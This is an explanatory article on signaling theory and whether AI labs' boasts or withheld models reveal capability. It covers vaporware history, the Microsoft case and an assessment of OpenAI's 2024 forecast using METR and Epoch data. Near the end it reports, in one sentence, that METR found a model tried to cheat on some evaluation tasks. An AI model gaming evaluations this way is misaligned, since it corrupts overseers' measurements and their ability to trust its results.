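# AI labs' claims about unreleased models, and whether withholding a product is evidence of capability

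## When an announcement or a withheld product carries information

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are organisations that build large AI models. They often have models that the public cannot use. Some are still in training, some are internal models that only the company's own staff use, and some are in restricted release to selected partners or vetted users. The labs tell investors, customers and governments that the next system is far better than the last, and occasionally that a system is too capable or too risky to sell. A preannouncement is a public statement about a product before customers can use it. Withholding means keeping a finished or nearly finished model from general customers, whatever the reason. General release, or shipping, means that any paying customer or the public can use the model.

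Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, but many of them, such as investors pricing shares or ministries drafting rules, have to make decisions that depend on how good it is. They know less than the company does, and they know it would prefer them to believe some things over others. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, mostly using the examples of used cars, job applicants and diamonds. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) lays out the standard set-up, in which a sender knows a fact about itself (its "type") that a receiver does not. The sender picks a signal, and the receiver sees it and acts on it. The receiver can infer the sender's type if each type picks a different signal (separating), but learns nothing if every type picks the same one (pooling). Here the sender is a lab and the type is the quality of its unreleased model. How much an outsider can learn depends on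 what the lab gives up by sending the signal and on whether anyone can check it.

### Talk that costs nothing

A statement is cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and listeners cannot check it at the time. Such a statement can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm, Rayco, that must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco does not. Suppose first that Sally is happiest in the job that suits her. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can simply ask her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can hardly monitor performance, so that Sally gets 2 from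 that job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

Between these extremes, talk can carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed communication between a better-informed sender and a receiver whose interests only partly coincide. In the standard case, the sender wants the receiver to believe something slightly better than the truth. Precise statements then lose their credibility because the sender would exaggerate each of them, but coarse ones can remain credible.

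Suppose, using invented numbers, that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender always wants the receiver to act as if it were 0.1 higher than it is. Talk can then convey at most two credible messages, "low" for quality below 0.3 and "high" for quality above it. The receiver takes "low" to mean 0.15 on average and "high" to mean 0.65. A sender with quality of exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to think it is 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so no sender gains by using the wrong word. If the sender wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the receiver can't learn anything even from these two words.

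A lab describing an unreleased model to investors is much like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability. The company wants investors to believe the model is a major advance, even if it is a modest one. Sobel writes that cheap talk can inform only if different types of sender want different responses. That condition sometimes holds. A company that tells investors its new model is a disappointment is more believable because it is speaking against its interest. A company may also want a regulator to think the model is harmless and customers to think it is powerful, but a public statement reaches both.

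AI labs announce models year after year, and outsiders eventually get to use many of them, so a false boast can damage a lab's reputation later. Spence's founding paper on signaling, *Job Market Signaling* (1973), deliberately studied people who enter a market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honesty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and being unable to lie as two ends of a continuum. In between, where lying carries a penalty that isn't too large, the theory predicts inflated claims, which listeners can partly discount if they know how much claims are usually inflated. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. In their account, listeners start with the usual meaning of the words and then judge whether to believe it, with questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?"

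### A boast and a test in numbers

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a calculation. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not estimates for any company. An outsider thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a lab's next model is a large leap. A leap here means an improvement well above the trend baseline, which is what the outsider would have predicted by extending the measured trend without hearing any announcement. The lab then boasts about the model. It would do so with probability 0.95 if the leap were real, but with probability 0.85 if it were not, since companies usually speak well of what they are about to sell. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. The outsider's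 new estimate is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.88 ≈ 0.32.

Suppose instead that an outside body tests the model, and that a model passes with probability 0.8 if it is a large leap and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 8, and a pass gives

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

The boast was sincere in every case where the leap was real, but it moved the estimate by only two percentage points because the lab would very likely have made it whether or not the leap was real. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, defines neutral news as a signal that is equally probable whatever the truth, and this boast comes close. If the chief executive repeats it at five conferences, the outsider has little more evidence than after the first.

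When almost every lab boasts, the absence of a boast is stronger evidence than a boast. With the same numbers, a lab does not boast with probability 0.05 if the leap is real and 0.15 if it is not, so hearing no boast should cut the estimate from 0.3 to 0.125.

### Proof, and the meaning of silence

Verifiable disclosure is evidence that an outsider can check without trusting the company, such as a computer-checked mathematical proof. The theory of verifiable disclosure concerns parties who can withhold information but cannot lie, and its main result is that they eventually disclose what they know.

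*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller whose closed box could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The buyers know that the seller knows the number, and anyone can count the apples after the sale, so a false label would be exposed. If the seller says nothing, the buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and got a better price. If the label reads "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by holding back and discloses the exact number.

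Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. By the same reasoning, an AI lab with an excellent model would prove it if doing so were easy. If the lab only boasts, outsiders should suspect that the evidence would be disappointing.

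That suspicion is justified only if the assumptions behind it hold. Milgrom's buyers can tell when the salesman is hiding something, but outsiders often do not know which tests a lab has run. They also cannot absorb every result. In a variant of the model, the salesman has more data than the buyer has time to consider, so he reports only his most favourable results. The buyer accounts for this by assuming that the unreported results are no better than the worst of those reported. The same reasoning applies to a table of hand-picked test scores.

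Competition weakens the inference more. Even when proof is easy to produce, publishing it may show rivals which methods work or how near the next product is. Suppose that in Grossman's apple example, publishing proof costs a seller the value of 20 apples, and every number of apples from zero to 100 is equally likely. A seller with 40 apples then nets 20 by proving it, which is also the average number in boxes with fewer than 40. Everyone below 40 therefore stays silent, and a buyer should expect a silent seller to have 20 apples on average instead of none. If the cost rises with quality, as it may when a better model contains more worth copying, some of the sellers with the highest quality stay silent too.

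Top performers also sometimes withhold evidence of their quality where trade secrets play no obvious part. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) reports Luca and Smith's finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites Bederson and colleagues' finding that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated restaurants do so to stand out from those below. Similarly, a lab that everyone already regards as the leader may see little need to prove how capable its next model is.

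Grossman shows that when proof costs more than the difference in value between the best product and the worst, nobody offers it and buyers cannot tell sellers apart. His example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to say and too vague to check. A warranty can sometimes replace proof. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss does not need to explain her whole record, because a lawyer who expected to lose would not offer those terms. A lab that sells monthly access to a model takes a similar but smaller risk, since disappointed customers can leave.

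Some claims are also easier to prove than their opposites. In an example of Sobel's, a pianist can show that she plays at least this well, but not that she can play no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Likewise, it is far easier for a lab to show that a model solves a problem than to show that it cannot do something dangerous.

### Costs that separate strong senders from weak ones

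When someone can't prove a claim, an action can serve as evidence instead. A costly signal is informative because a sender who lacked the quality it signals would not benefit from sending it.

In Spence's education example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Education does not raise their productivity. Getting y units of it costs the less productive workers y, but costs the more productive workers only y/2 because they find it easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get y* units if 2 − y* is less than 1, which means y* is above 1. The more productive workers will get them if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups correctly.

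Education separates the two groups only because its cost differs between them. If it cost both groups y, the requirement would have to be above 1 to keep one group out and below 1 to draw the other in, which is impossible. Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for the better sender, which economists know as the sorting condition or single-crossing condition. He adds in a footnote that a signal's cost may fall with one kind of capability and not with another, so an action can be good evidence of one trait and no evidence of another.

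### Why withholding is a poor signal of strength

Withholding a model costs a company the revenue it would have earned, and a company with a better model normally loses more. This cost therefore doesn't normally make withholding a credible signal of capability. To satisfy the sorting condition for such a signal, withholding would have to cost less for companies with better models.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing its model is worth 10 to a strong lab and 2 to a weak one. Withholding the model is worth 3 to either lab if observers take it as a sign of strength, a figure held fixed for simplicity. The strong lab releases because 10 is more than 3, and the weak lab withholds because 3 is more than 2. Since only the weak lab withholds, an observer who took withholding as a sign of strength would always be wrong.

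The usual reply is that powerful models can do harm. Suppose that misuse after release would reduce the strong lab's payoff by 9, through lawsuits, regulation or its own concern for the victims, and that the weak lab's model is not capable enough to do harm. The strong lab now gets only 1 from releasing and 3 from withholding, so it withholds. The weak lab also withholds, since it still gets 2 from releasing and 3 from withholding. Observers therefore can't tell the two labs apart by whether they withhold.

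If a credible external evaluation would show that the weak lab's model is ordinary, the lab no longer gains reputation by withholding it, and does better to release it for a payoff of 2.

| Situation | Strong lab: release or withhold | Weak lab: release or withhold | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss from misuse | 10 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Weak lab only |
| Misuse would cost the strong lab 9 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Both |
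| The same loss, with outside tests | 1 or 3 | 2 or 0 | Strong lab only |

In the last row, withholding does coincide with strength, but observers had evidence of it from the test before they looked at the release decision.

In the middle row, misuse restores the sorting condition, because withholding now costs the strong lab a net 1 and the weak lab 2. A reputational reward between 1 and 2 would separate them, just as a requirement between 1 and 2 separated Spence's workers, but a reward of 3 leads both to withhold. Holding the reward at 3 makes the case look somewhat bleaker than it is. Sceptical observers would give a withholding lab less credit, and once the reward fell to 2, some weak labs would go back to selling. Withholding could then carry some information even without a test, but only if observers already had good grounds to believe that the danger was real and fell mainly on the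 strong lab, which is much of what they were trying to find out.

### Capability and concern about harm

A company's decision to withhold a model might reflect how capable the model is or how much the company cares about harm. A model withheld by a cautious company can be less capable than one released by a reckless company.

Once a test has settled how capable the model is, withholding becomes better evidence about the company. In the example above, a strong lab that withholds gives up 10 and gains 3 in reputation, so it must put the loss from misuse above 7. Outsiders learn something about how heavily the lab weighs potential harm, but not why. Fear of lawsuits and concern for victims can both lead it to expect a loss above 7. If the lab lacks the computing power to serve customers, release was worth less than 10, and the loss need not exceed 7. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence,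 1981) describes the same difficulty with education, where quite different explanations of who studies and who earns more predict the same visible pattern. Telling them apart requires seeing what would have happened under other choices. The closest substitute for a lab is to watch what it does when circumstances change, for instance whether it still withholds the model once it has enough computing power.

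A sender with two hidden traits generally needs two signals to reveal them, as the textbook chapter *Signalling* illustrates with companies that issue new stock. Statements of principle are a weak candidate for the second signal. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers and argues that explicit ethical commitments signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave accordingly. She also notes that signals requiring enough sacrifice to be convincing might be incompatible with competitive success.

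Publicity can make a lab's decision to withhold a model even harder to interpret. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models senders who differ both in how they would act if unobserved and in how easily they can change their behavior to impress observers. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their ability to impress and less about how they would act unobserved, and adding observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. A lab that withholds a model quietly, with no investors or reporters to impress, gives better evidence of caution than one that announces the decision at a press conference.

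## Software announced before it was ready

The best-measured record of how preannouncements compare with deliveries comes from personal-computer software. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) compares the announced and actual release dates of 123 software products from 1985 to 1995. The products came out 3.5 months late on average, and about 47% were more than three months late. The comparison leaves out products that were never released, since they have no actual release date. The industry calls an announced product that arrives much later than promised, or never, vaporware.

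### Honest and deliberate lateness

The length of a delay was almost unrelated to how far ahead the company had announced the product. The correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bayus and colleagues took this as a sign that some companies deliberately named false dates. If every date were an honest forecast, dates set a year ahead should miss by more than dates set a month ahead, because more can go wrong in a year. A company that names an early date to keep customers away from a rival has no such reason to be more accurate when the date is near.

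Managers may also add more slack to distant dates, or announce far ahead only the products they feel sure of. Either habit could hide the usual tendency of forecasts to be less accurate the further ahead they are made. Lateness is normal in software. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, 2004) cites a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, of which 84% failed to finish on time, on budget and with all their features. Companies cancelled more than 30% of the projects.

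Wu and colleagues argue that a delay can depend on whether a company is able to ship on time, whether it wants to, and whether its customers and partners can punish it for being late. A finding often fits more than one of these explanations. For example, Bayus and colleagues found that long delays were less common at larger companies, which may have better engineers, more reputation to protect or more reason to fear regulators. An outsider who sees only the missed date can't tell which explanation is right.

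### Announcements and silence aimed at rivals

In Bayus and colleagues' model, a company announces a false release date to stop competitors from developing a similar product. This can work because competitors don't know the company's development costs, so they can't tell whether the date is realistic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would gain 4 by developing its own product if the announcer turns out to be late, and lose 6 if the announcer ships on time. Half of announcers are fast and half are slow, but all promise the same early date. The rival's expected gain is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so it stays out. A slow company's bluff therefore works, and the company benefits as long as keeping the rival out is worth more than the penalty for missing the date. If only 30% of announcers were fast, the rival would expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 and would go ahead, so bluffing deters rivals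 only when enough announcers meet their dates.

An announcement may also attract rivals by suggesting that a market is worth entering. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) models an established company and a possible entrant, each with its own private estimate of how large the market for a new product will be. If the established company is known to forecast well, the entrant can take its announcement as a sign that the market is promising. Such a company announces a real product only if doing so would greatly increase demand. Otherwise, it prefers to stay silent about the product, which the paper calls suddenware. If the company forecasts poorly, its announcement reveals little about the market but still signals competition, so it may announce a product it has no intention of developing.

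### How reputation can make an announcement informative

The usual defence of preannouncements is that a company caught breaking its promises will lose credibility and sales. Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood made this argument in 1983 when defending IBM, which the US Department of Justice had accused of announcing its System/360 computers prematurely to hurt competitors. In *Vaporware* (2005), Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm worked out when the risk to a company's reputation is enough to keep it honest. They derived the penalty for false announcements from how buyers respond afterwards, instead of assuming one as Bayus and colleagues had.

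In their model, a company develops one new product in each of two cycles. Each product has high quality (H) with probability θ and low quality (L) otherwise. θ measures how good the company's research is and stays the same in both cycles. The company knows its own θ, but buyers know only how θ varies across companies. In each cycle, the company learns the quality q of its coming product and makes an announcement m, either H or L. Buyers then choose between buying another seller's existing product and waiting. They can't do both because switching later would cost too much. The new product then arrives and everyone sees its quality.

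The new product is better than the existing one even when its quality is low. The company expects a profit from each buyer who waits, π_H if quality is high and a smaller amount, π_L, if it is low. With only one cycle, the company would therefore announce high quality (H) whether or not it was true, and buyers would ignore the announcement. The same is true in the second of two cycles, because no later sales depend on what the company says then.

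The first cycle is different, because buyers in the second cycle remember what the company announced and what it delivered. A company with a low-quality product can claim H and win more buyers now, or admit L and keep more of them next time. It tells the truth if

δ × (N_LL − N_HL) × [θπ_H + (1 − θ)π_L] ≥ (N_H − N_L) × π_L.

Here N_H and N_L are the numbers of buyers who wait in the first cycle after hearing H or L. N_LL is the number who wait in the second cycle if the company admitted that its first product was poor, and N_HL is the number if it lied. δ is the weight of the second cycle relative to the first. The right-hand side is the gain from lying, and it is the same for every company. The left-hand side rises with θ because a company with better research is more likely to have a high-quality product to sell to the buyers it keeps. Reputation is therefore worth more to such a company,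 which is a form of the sorting condition in Spence's education example.

If δ is large enough, there is a cut-off θ* such that

- if θ ≥ θ*, then m = q;
- if θ < θ*, then m = H, whatever q is.

In words, companies with research above the cut-off always tell the truth in the first cycle, and those below it always claim high quality.

Suppose, for example, that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, π_H is twice π_L, and the number of buyers who wait rises linearly with their estimate of quality. If δ is about 0.86, the cut-off is 0.5. Without an announcement, buyers would put the chance of high quality at 0.5. Hearing H raises it to only 0.57, while hearing L lowers it to zero. In the second cycle, buyers give a company that admitted to a poor product a 0.67 chance of high quality, and one that lied about it a 0.22 chance.

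With the same numbers, if δ is below 0.375, even the best companies lie about a poor product, and buyers learn nothing from their announcements. Every company would be honest only if the second market mattered three times as much as the first. A large prize today therefore makes announcements less believable, however many products the company plans to sell later. Even when δ is high enough, buyers might ignore all announcements, because the model always allows that outcome.

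Levy (1995), in another paper called *Vaporware*, found that companies whose upgrades will be late announce false release dates only if buyers expect the truth. Successful vaporware therefore exploits a reputation for honesty. A good record is some reason to believe a company, but it also makes lying more profitable.

Choi and colleagues show that buyers in their model are better off on average when companies are allowed to make announcements, even false ones, because buyers discount what they hear. They warn that this may not hold where a product's value depends on how many other people use it. They cite some evidence that announcements make buyers wait in such markets. Dranove and Gandal found that the preannouncement of DIVX, a rival disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD.

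### How investors reacted

Studies of share prices give an idea of how much investors believe preannouncements. They usually measure abnormal returns, the changes in a company's share price that movements in the wider market don't explain.

Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) studied preannouncements of software and hardware. Only companies that gave specific information about the product earned positive abnormal returns in the short term. In the longer term, companies gained if they kept updating the market on the product's progress. Both gains were larger for more credible companies. Specific details matter because investors can hold a company to a promise of "a faster version in March with these functions" much more easily than to a promise of something exciting next year.

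Investors also punish missed dates. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) examined 101 companies that announced a delay and found that the news cut their market value by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. Investors must have at least partly believed the original dates, or the delays would not have surprised them. But a delay also postpones revenue and may reveal trouble in development, so the loss is not purely a penalty for a broken promise.

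Mishra and Dalman (2023) studied how share prices respond when a preannounced product arrives. According to emlyon business school's *Companies, when to fanfare in product announcements?*, they took 149 product announcements that had followed a preannouncement in the previous year and classed 78 of the preannouncements as costly and 71 as costless. Netflix's 2011 statement that it had agreed to pay $1 billion for streaming rights was costly, while Coca-Cola's 2005 statement that it would add new flavours was costless. Share prices rose at the product announcement only if the preannouncement had been costless, probably because investors had already believed the costly preannouncements but had doubted the costless ones until the product arrived.

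The theory of cheap talk predicts this pattern, but the study can't show how often costless promises come true. It includes only products that the companies went on to announce, and the researchers sorted the preannouncements partly by keywords such as "development cost", which a company can mention without having committed much money.

Investors' reactions are also a poor guide to how good a product will be. Talay, Akdeniz and Kirca, writing for the American Marketing Association, found that short-term share-price reactions to preannouncements of new cars generally did not predict how well the cars later did. Investors welcomed the Chevrolet SSR, which General Motors dropped after three years, and disliked the Honda Ridgeline, which lasted. Their reactions were more reliable when the preannouncement was detailed, the brand had a good reputation and the product was only an incremental improvement.

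### Vaporware in the Microsoft case

In 1994 the Department of Justice accused Microsoft of using restrictive licences to protect its dominance in operating systems, and filed a proposed settlement on the same day. Judge Stanley Sporkin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. He refused to approve it in his *Memorandum Opinion* of February 1995, partly because it did not deal with vaporware.

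Sporkin defined vaporware as announcing a product before it is ready solely to stop consumers from buying a competitor's product that is already or nearly on sale, and he called the practice "deceitful on its face". He had two internal Microsoft documents in which employees listed their achievements. One employee had written "QB3 preannounce to hold off Turbo buyers". Turbo was a brand of Microsoft's rival Borland. The other described a plan to preannounce "with an aggressive communications campaign" to reduce Borland's advantage from being first. Microsoft accepted that the documents were authentic but denied that they described vaporware. Its lawyer used that term only for cases where no product existed at all.

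He worried especially about operating systems, because customers who switch may have to give up their old applications. If a better system was already on sale, but Microsoft said it would soon have an equally good one that ran those applications, customers might not even consider the rival. In this situation, Choi and colleagues would not rely on buyers' scepticism for protection.

In its *Memorandum of the United States of America*, filed a few weeks before the ruling, the U.S. Department of Justice argued for a different standard, under which preannouncements break antitrust law only if they are knowingly false and help a company gain, keep or use market power. Its lawyers knew of no case in which a court had found that a false preannouncement had that effect. They argued that intending to take sales from a competitor was not enough, since ordinary competition has the same aim and honest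 statements about coming products help buyers.

An appeals court reversed Sporkin's decision in June 1995. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, Silberman (1995) held that Sporkin had exceeded his authority and noted that the government had never charged Microsoft with vaporware. He also recorded Microsoft's explanation that independent developers need early notice of new products so they can start writing compatible software. The courts therefore never settled whether Microsoft's announcements were false. The employees' notes are good evidence of why the company announced products early, but they don't establish that the announcements were false, since a true announcement can also hurt a rival.

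### The Osborne effect

A company that announces its next product may also lose sales of the current one. This is known as the Osborne effect, after Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers that went bankrupt in 1983. In the usual version of the story, which Wu and colleagues repeat, Osborne announced its next machine too early, customers stopped buying the current one, and the company ran out of cash.

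The story is doubtful. The Register's *No Osborne effect at Osborne* (2005) quotes Charles Eicher, a repair technician, who summarised the memoir of the company's founder, Adam Osborne. According to Eicher, the new model was already shipping and selling well when an executive found $150,000 of leftover motherboards for the old one. The company spent $2 million trying to turn them into finished computers, including the cost of new moulds for the cases, and never recovered. Eicher warned that his figures might be off, and Osborne, as the founder, had reasons to blame a subordinate. But John Dvorak, who co-wrote the memoir, confirmed the account. The Henry Ford's *The Rise and Fall of the Osborne Computer Corporation* also rejects the usual story. It blames internal politics and manufacturing problems, followed soon after by competition from IBM-compatible machines.

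Eicher did mention months of postponed sales, so the announcement may have hurt the company without destroying it. Dvorak suggested North Star Computers as a better example. Around 1978, the company announced a disk controller that would double storage capacity for the same price, before it had any to sell. Sales of the old controller stopped, and North Star almost went broke while it hurried to produce the new one.

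A preannouncement can be more credible when it puts current sales at risk. An honest company gets many of the waiting customers back when the new product arrives, while a dishonest one loses sales now and disappoints those customers later. The announcement therefore costs the honest company less, as a costly signal requires. A company with little to sell now takes no such risk.

### Which conditions carry over to AI labs

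AI labs release new models often, so they have a reputation to protect, and that reputation is worth most to a lab that expects its later models to be strong. But the stakes of a single announcement can also be very high. If a lab is raising an unusually large sum on the promise of one model, it is like a company with a low δ, which puts little weight on future payoffs, and outsiders should trust its claims less.

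Choi's buyers must choose between buying now and waiting, whereas most customers of AI labs pay by the month or by the amount they use. They can use today's model and switch when a better one appears, so an announcement does less to keep them from a rival. It also does less damage to the lab's own sales, since a subscriber who hears about a better model due next spring has little reason to cancel now. The risk of the Osborne effect therefore does little to deter AI labs from making dishonest claims. Investors and customers signing multi-year contracts are closer to Choi's buyers because they can't easily reverse their decisions.

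Like Microsoft, AI labs have an innocent reason to announce early, because other companies build products on their models and need to plan. Investors' preference for specific claims also applies to AI labs, since outsiders can check a claim that names a test, a score and a release date. But the claims that matter most here are about large leaps, and Talay and colleagues found that investors' reactions were more reliable for incremental improvements.

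The 47% figure measures missed dates, so it should not be used to estimate how often AI labs exaggerate. Missed dates are easy to check, but people may still disagree about whether a model was a major advance months after its release. The threat to a company's reputation depends on Choi and colleagues' assumption that everyone sees a product's true quality once it arrives. If a lab describes an internal model that it never releases and no outsider ever tests, nobody can show that it exaggerated, so the lab has little reputational reason to be accurate.

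## OpenAI's 2024 claim that its systems would soon look "laughably bad"

In early May 2024 Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference of investors and executives that the AI systems of the day would soon seem "laughably bad". Nobody outside OpenAI could check this at the time. Since then OpenAI has released many models, and independent groups have run them on the same tests as GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in early 2024. Their results make it possible to score the remark as a forecast.

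### What Lightcap and Altman said

Lightcap was repeating a point that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already made. In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman about GPT-4's most impressive capabilities. Altman replied that "it kind of sucks, relative to where we need to get to" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*). The article's headline kept only the first half of that reply. Altman also predicted, more precisely, that the "delta" between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be the same as between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

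A few weeks later, Altman spoke at Stanford University. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is the dumbest AI model* quotes him calling ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best" and GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever ever have to use again". He added that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, and GPT-6 a lot smarter than GPT-5.

On a panel at the Milken Institute Global Conference, Lightcap said he thought that "in the next couple of 12 months", "the systems that we use today will be laughably bad", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will be so good within a year*. He expected later models to do more complex work and act like a teammate.

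All these remarks promote OpenAI's next model by disparaging the one it was selling, so they were not necessarily against its own interest. Customers paid by the month, so there was little risk that they would put off buying until the better model arrived (the Osborne effect). OpenAI also needed a great deal of money. At Stanford, Altman said he didn't care whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, provided it stayed on course to create far more value than it spent. Investors accept such spending more easily if they expect the next models to be much better.

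### A forecast with no measure and a loose deadline

"The next couple of 12 months" could mean one year or two. Tom's Guide and Windows Central's *OpenAI executive claims today's ChatGPT will seem "laughably bad"* both took it to mean one. If GPT-4 had still seemed respectable in May 2025, Lightcap could have said he meant 2026.

He also didn't name a test, a task or a successor, or say that the better systems would come from OpenAI. The task matters because a programmer may find a model laughable while a customer who uses it to sort emails finds it adequate. On a generous reading, the claim could fail only if progress almost stopped across the industry for two years. Altman's "dumbest model" remark is even harder to refute, because nobody has to use any model and the remark has no deadline.

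Scoring the claim requires details that Lightcap left out. This section compares OpenAI's models of early May 2024 with the best model it had released 12 and 24 months later. Two measures are suitable, and both appeared after he spoke.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first times skilled professionals on the tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

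The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks, but developers can inflate their scores by training models for particular tests. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

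### The score after one year and after two

When Lightcap spoke, OpenAI's best model was the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 127.6 on Epoch AI's index (90% interval 123.0 to 128.8). A year later, OpenAI's best was o3, released in April 2025, at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). By Epoch's rule of thumb, that gain of 19 points corresponds to completing tasks about 15 times as long. After two years, the best was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7.

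METR's figures show a similar pattern. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks than the original study, reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and 121 minutes for o3. The intervals are wide (1.6 to 6.9 minutes and 74 to 201 minutes) but far apart. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later estimates differ somewhat from these.

The two-year figure is much less certain. METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 by early May 2026. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about seven weeks after the two-year mark, METR (2026) found that the model had tried to cheat on some tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gives 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers neither number robust, but even 5 hours, the low end of the interval, is more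 than 80 times GPT-4's figure.

On software tasks, Lightcap's forecast had come true by its earliest plausible deadline, since a model that manages a few minutes' work does look laughably bad beside one that manages two hours' work. The case is weaker for everyday conversation. Okemwa (2025), in *Sam Altman says GPT-4 "kind of sucks" as OpenAI discontinues its model*, reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, days before the first anniversary of Lightcap's remark. OpenAI said that GPT-4o consistently beat GPT-4 in writing, coding and other subjects. But even the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores less than 2 points above GPT-4 Turbo on Epoch's index, and OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4 to developers. A company may also retire a model because its successor is faster or cheaper to run.

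Altman's "dumbest model" remark has held up well. Every OpenAI model that Epoch scored from May 2024 to July 2026 beat the original GPT-4. The closest was GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, which scored less than a point above the original GPT-4 and slightly below GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the trend already implied

Listeners learn little from a correct forecast if the trend baseline already implied it. Nobody could have looked up that baseline in May 2024. METR first published its measurements in March 2025, when Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch's index came later. The baseline is therefore a reconstruction of what a careful outsider might have worked out from the test results of the time.

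Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the highest score on its index from late 2021 to late 2025. The score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. An outsider in May 2024 could have known only the earlier, slower rate.

| Measure | Early May 2024 | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index, OpenAI's best model | 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 147.1 (o3) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
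| Capability index, trend baseline | 127.6 | about 136 | about 144 |
| Time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | 121 minutes (o3) | about 11.3 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol, seven weeks late) |

OpenAI beat the baseline by about 11 points in the first year and 17 over two years. Most of that lead came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. Its best non-reasoning model at the 12-month mark was GPT-4.5, which scores 137.6, close to the baseline.

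The size of the surplus depends on the measure and the starting point. Extending METR's seven-month doubling from GPT-4's launch in March 2023 predicts a time horizon for o3 of about 80 minutes on the original tasks, but METR measured 94 minutes. On the newer tasks, the prediction is 52 minutes, and METR measured 121.

Ordinary progress would probably have made GPT-4 look as poor as GPT-3.5 within two years, so Lightcap's claim didn't depend on the surplus. On the trend alone, GPT-4 Turbo would have been 8 points behind the best model after a year and 17 behind after two. GPT-3.5 is only about 7 points behind GPT-4 in the data that Epoch used to fit the trend, yet Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* described it as useful as a proof of concept but not for much else.

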